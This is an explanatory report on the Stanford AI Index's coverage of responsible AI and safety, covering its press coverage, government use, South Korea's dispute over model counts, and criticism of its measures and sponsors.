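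The 2025 chapter comes closest to discussing loss of control in its section on agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions for a user. In one simulated test, even the safest agents failed in 23.9% of critical scenarios, with errors such as sending money to the wrong place. These failures matter for anyone who gives an agent access to a bank account, but they are very different from people losing the ability to stop a system.

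The 2026 chapter added human oversight as a dimension of responsible AI, with the example of an employer who must have a person review an AI tool's decisions to reject job applicants. In the McKinsey survey, 44% of organisations considered autonomous or unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, and 29% were working to reduce it. Both the example and the survey item concern control over AI in everyday business.

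Stanford HAI also mapped government AI safety institutes, which study risks from advanced AI, and listed those in Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Israel as fully operational. The map does not include the results of the institutes' tests. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 chapter has a section on loss of control or on developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable.

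## How have researchers, governments and the press received and used the Index?

Most public reactions to the AI Index are about particular numbers, such as how many AI models come from a country, rather than its growing coverage of ethics and policy. Journalists write about the newer chapters too, but they mostly repeat what Stanford HAI highlights.

### Press coverage of three editions

VentureBeat (2017) covered the first edition mainly as business news. It reported that startups and venture capital had grown, though venture capital and the AI Vibrancy Index had recently declined slightly. It also noted that the edition did not address race, gender or ways to mitigate AI's impact on society, omissions the committee had "freely" admitted.

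A less enthusiastic opinion piece in SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, cited the same edition's benchmark results and then quoted the committee's warning that performance may fall dramatically if a task changes even slightly. The writer concluded that current methods did not qualify as "intelligent".

VentureBeat (2022) opened its coverage of the Index with record AI funding and growing bias in language models. Private investment had more than doubled in a year, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of newly funded companies had fallen from 762 to 746. VentureBeat also repeated the Index's figure of 29% more toxicity in a large model and inferred that toxicity rises with general capability, although training data had affected toxicity more than model size had.

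The Index also reported that researchers with industry affiliations had published 71% more work at conferences and workshops on fairness. VentureBeat found this encouraging but covered it more sceptically than the Index did, citing reports that many corporate ethics teams had little power. It quoted Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who had argued in 2019 that companies promote "ethical AI" to avoid restrictive laws. Ochigame was not writing about the Index, but the argument is a reason not to treat papers from companies as evidence of better conduct.

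Stanford HAI's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) emphasised safety and governance, warning that the systems needed to govern and evaluate AI were "falling dangerously behind". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) mentioned safety concerns in its headline but gave no figures on incidents or safety tests. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) led with the finding that 73% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public.

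AI News (2026) complained that most coverage had skipped the safety sections. Its own article described the mostly empty table of responsible AI benchmarks, in which only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two tests.

Some press reports omitted or changed details from the Index. Stanford HAI wrote that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, had risen from 60% to nearly 100% "of meeting the human baseline". The Decoder left out the baseline, so its readers could conclude that models now solve almost every problem in the test. The Next Web wrote that the water used to run GPT-4o could sustain 12 million people, ten times the figure in the Index's list of main findings.

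Press coverage seems to have followed the Index's new chapters rather than prompted them. The ethics chapter dates from 2019, and VentureBeat's article on bias came out when the Index first published measurements of bias. In 2026, reporters described a gap that the institute's announcement had already stressed. But a few articles about three editions cannot establish a trend in coverage. They also cannot separate the Index's influence from that of other news, because growing public concern about AI could have affected both the Index's editors and the reporters.

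### Use by governments and policy organisations

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024), a web page for the seventh edition, states that high-level policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to the Index. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) adds that government agencies around the world use it and that the team has briefed companies including Accenture, IBM and Wells Fargo. Neither source names a law, national strategy or parliamentary paper that cites the Index, so readers cannot tell from these claims whether it influenced any decision.

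Stanford HAI (2025) reports that the 2025 edition had drawn 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads by September 2025. These figures show considerable interest, but not how many readers work in government. Stanford HAI also condensed the policy findings into a separate digest, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025).

The OECD posted the 2019 chapter on societal considerations on its AI policy website in June 2020, as *AI Index Report 2019* (2020). It labelled the chapter with themes such as accountability, human-centred values, and robustness, security and safety. A disclaimer said the opinions were the authors' own and did not necessarily reflect the OECD's official views, so the posting helped policymakers find the chapter but was not an endorsement. The 2026 edition in turn uses the OECD's incident monitor, and Jack Clark lists the OECD as one of his affiliations.

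Policy researchers also use the Index. Brookings (2026), a think tank in Washington, hosted a presentation of the ninth edition two days after its release, followed by a discussion of AI's effects on the economy and jobs. Elham Tabassi, a member of the Index's steering committee, works at Brookings. In South Korea, the software policy institute SPRi published an issue report on the 2025 edition, *AI Index 2025의 주요 내용 및 시사점* ("Main contents and implications of AI Index 2025").

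South Korea's government provides the clearest example of official use. The day after the 2026 edition came out, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that the country ranked third in notable AI models, first in AI patents per person and fourth in adopting industrial robots, according to MLex's *South Korea ranks third in notable AI models* (2026). The ministry used the Index as a national scorecard, choosing figures that measured output and adoption rather than safety or fairness.

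### South Korea's dispute over model counts

Two years earlier, the same ministry had questioned the Index's data. The 2024 edition listed 109 new foundation models (general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks) from the United States, 20 from China, eight from Britain and none from South Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* (2024). It also ranked South Korea first in AI patents per 100,000 people, with 10.26 compared with 4.23 in the United States.

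Kim Ju-ho, a computer scientist at the Korean university KAIST, wrote in *Where is our AI command center?* that the count placed his country behind the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. He reported that some experts had joined the ministry in doubting the data. Ha Jung-woo, who led AI work at the Korean company Naver Cloud, objected on social media. But the Index's commentary had warned that it might have missed Korean and Chinese models, according to *Jungwoo Ha Naver Cloud AI Innovation Center Director* (2024), a blog's copy of a news article. If so, the count of zero meant only that the compilers had found no Korean models, not that none existed.

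There is little evidence of how the Index's team responded in 2024. *South Korea Moves to Address Misrepresentation in AI Research* (2024), a short summary on a social network, reported that the chief editor was interested in working with Korean authorities on later editions. Stanford HAI does not seem to have corrected the 2024 count. After the next edition listed one Korean model, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025) still gave the earlier figure as zero and called it "humiliating".

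Some Koreans thought the protest was a distraction. *The Sad Reality of Domestic AI* (2024), by the researchers' network Dr. Kim's Network, criticised people who had complained to the Index's authors and published their emails. It argued that Korean companies should build models with more international influence, which may be good advice but does not address whether the count was right.

In 2026 a complaint did lead to a correction. The ninth edition first listed five notable Korean models, behind 50 American and 30 Chinese ones. On April 23, ten days after publication, the ministry announced that Stanford HAI would raise the number to eight (The Asia Business Daily, *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five*, 2026). DigitalToday (2026) wrote that the ministry had pointed out omissions and requested further checks. The ministry had a stake in the result because five of the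 eight models came from the government's development programme.

The correction left South Korea in third place but raised its count by 60%. Three more American models would have raised the US count by only 6%. Small omissions therefore matter most for countries with few models, and they also make those countries' year-to-year changes unreliable. Reading the Korean figures as growth from zero to eight would be especially misleading, because the disputed 2024 figure was for foundation models and the 2026 figure is for "notable" ones.

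The second category depends on human judgement, because the research group Epoch AI picks notable models by criteria such as technical advances, historical significance and citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that the resulting dataset is "not a census" of all AI models. A ministry or newspaper that turns the counts into a ranking can easily leave out this caveat.

### Criticism of what the Index measures

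Jeffrey Funk, a technology writer, and Gary Smith, an economist, called the Index a "well-intentioned hodgepodge" in a 2020 Mind Matters article, *Stanford's AI Index Report*. They argued that few of the 2019 highlights measured progress in AI. They compared counts of papers and conference attendance to the website "hits" that investors followed during the dot-com bubble. Companies had inflated their hits by filling their pages with images, each of which counted as a hit.

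Funk and Smith wanted to know whether AI was raising productivity. The 2026 edition partly answers this by citing studies that found gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development but weaker or negative effects in work that required more judgement. Funk and Smith's criticism of the measures has held up better than their doubts about AI's future. They quoted a warning from Facebook's head of AI that nobody could afford experiments costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but private investment in American AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025.

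They also objected that success on tests does not guarantee success in practice. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but disappointed in health care, and self-driving cars did better in the laboratory than on roads. The Index now reports this problem itself, which is its best reply. In 2026, robots succeeded at 89.4% of tasks in one software simulation but only 12% of household tasks. Stanford HAI also cited a review of widely used benchmarks that found between 2% and 42% of the questions invalid. Invalid questions can lower a model's score as well as raise it, because an incorrect answer key can mark a correct response as wrong.

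Rodney Brooks's objection to counting robot shipments, which the Index printed in 2018, has had less effect. Stanford HAI still reports industrial robot installations, with China's share of the world total rising from 51.1% in 2023 to 54% in 2024. The best defence of these figures is that they now appear in the economy chapter, where they can describe automation whether or not the robots use AI. In 2022 the Index also added a survey of robotic arms, and Stanford HAI reported that their median price had fallen from $42,000 in 2017 to $22,600 in 2021. Cheaper arms make research more affordable, but their price, like the number of shipments, is a poor measure of the AI inside them. The results for household tasks come closer to what Brooks wanted.

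The AI Index has acknowledged a different weakness in incident counts, which also rise when people report more cases. The McKinsey survey doesn't depend on news coverage because it asks organisations directly. AI News noted that the share of organisations rating their own response to incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18% in a year. Organisations may have judged themselves more strictly rather than become worse at responding.

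### Sponsors and committee members

Some of the Index's money comes from companies whose products it measures, as it did at the launch. Stanford HAI's page for the 2024 edition lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the data company Quid as supporting partners. Quid also supplies the Index with data. Google and OpenAI supported the 2026 edition too, according to The Next Web.

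Five of the 18 steering committee members in 2026 list a company among their affiliations:

- Jack Clark, Anthropic
- James Manyika, Google
- Juan Carlos Niebles, Salesforce
- Yoav Shoham, AI21 Labs
- Terah Lyons, JPMorgan Chase

These connections create a conflict of interest even if nobody tries to influence a result. Committee members help decide what the Index covers, and a company could benefit as much from a favourable choice of measures as from a favourable score. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, does well in two of the 2026 edition's comparisons, with the top-performing model in March 2026 and the only model with results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

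The strongest reply is that the Index publishes findings its sponsors would probably not welcome. The Next Web read the conclusion that responsible AI was falling behind as an "implicit critique" of the companies that had helped fund the report. The institute also releases the raw data behind its charts, so outsiders can check many of the figures. One sponsor, Open Philanthropy, has funded research on catastrophic risks from AI, so the sponsors do not all have the same interests. Sponsors could still influence which subjects the Index leaves out, but there is no direct evidence that they do.

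### Expert views on the wider scope

Researchers have written much less about whether the Index should have expanded into ethics and policy. Funk and Smith included the 2019 highlight on ethics in their list, but only as another figure that did not measure AI's progress. Ochigame criticised companies' use of ethics, and VentureBeat applied that argument to the Index's subject matter, but none of these sources assessed the newer chapters.

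AI ethics scholars and researchers concerned with catastrophic risk do not appear to have published a sustained critique of the change, though newsletters and online forums may contain shorter discussions. The lack of such a critique does not necessarily mean they approve. Much of the Index's material on ethics and safety comes from benchmarks, surveys and databases that other groups maintain, so specialists can consult and criticise those sources directly.
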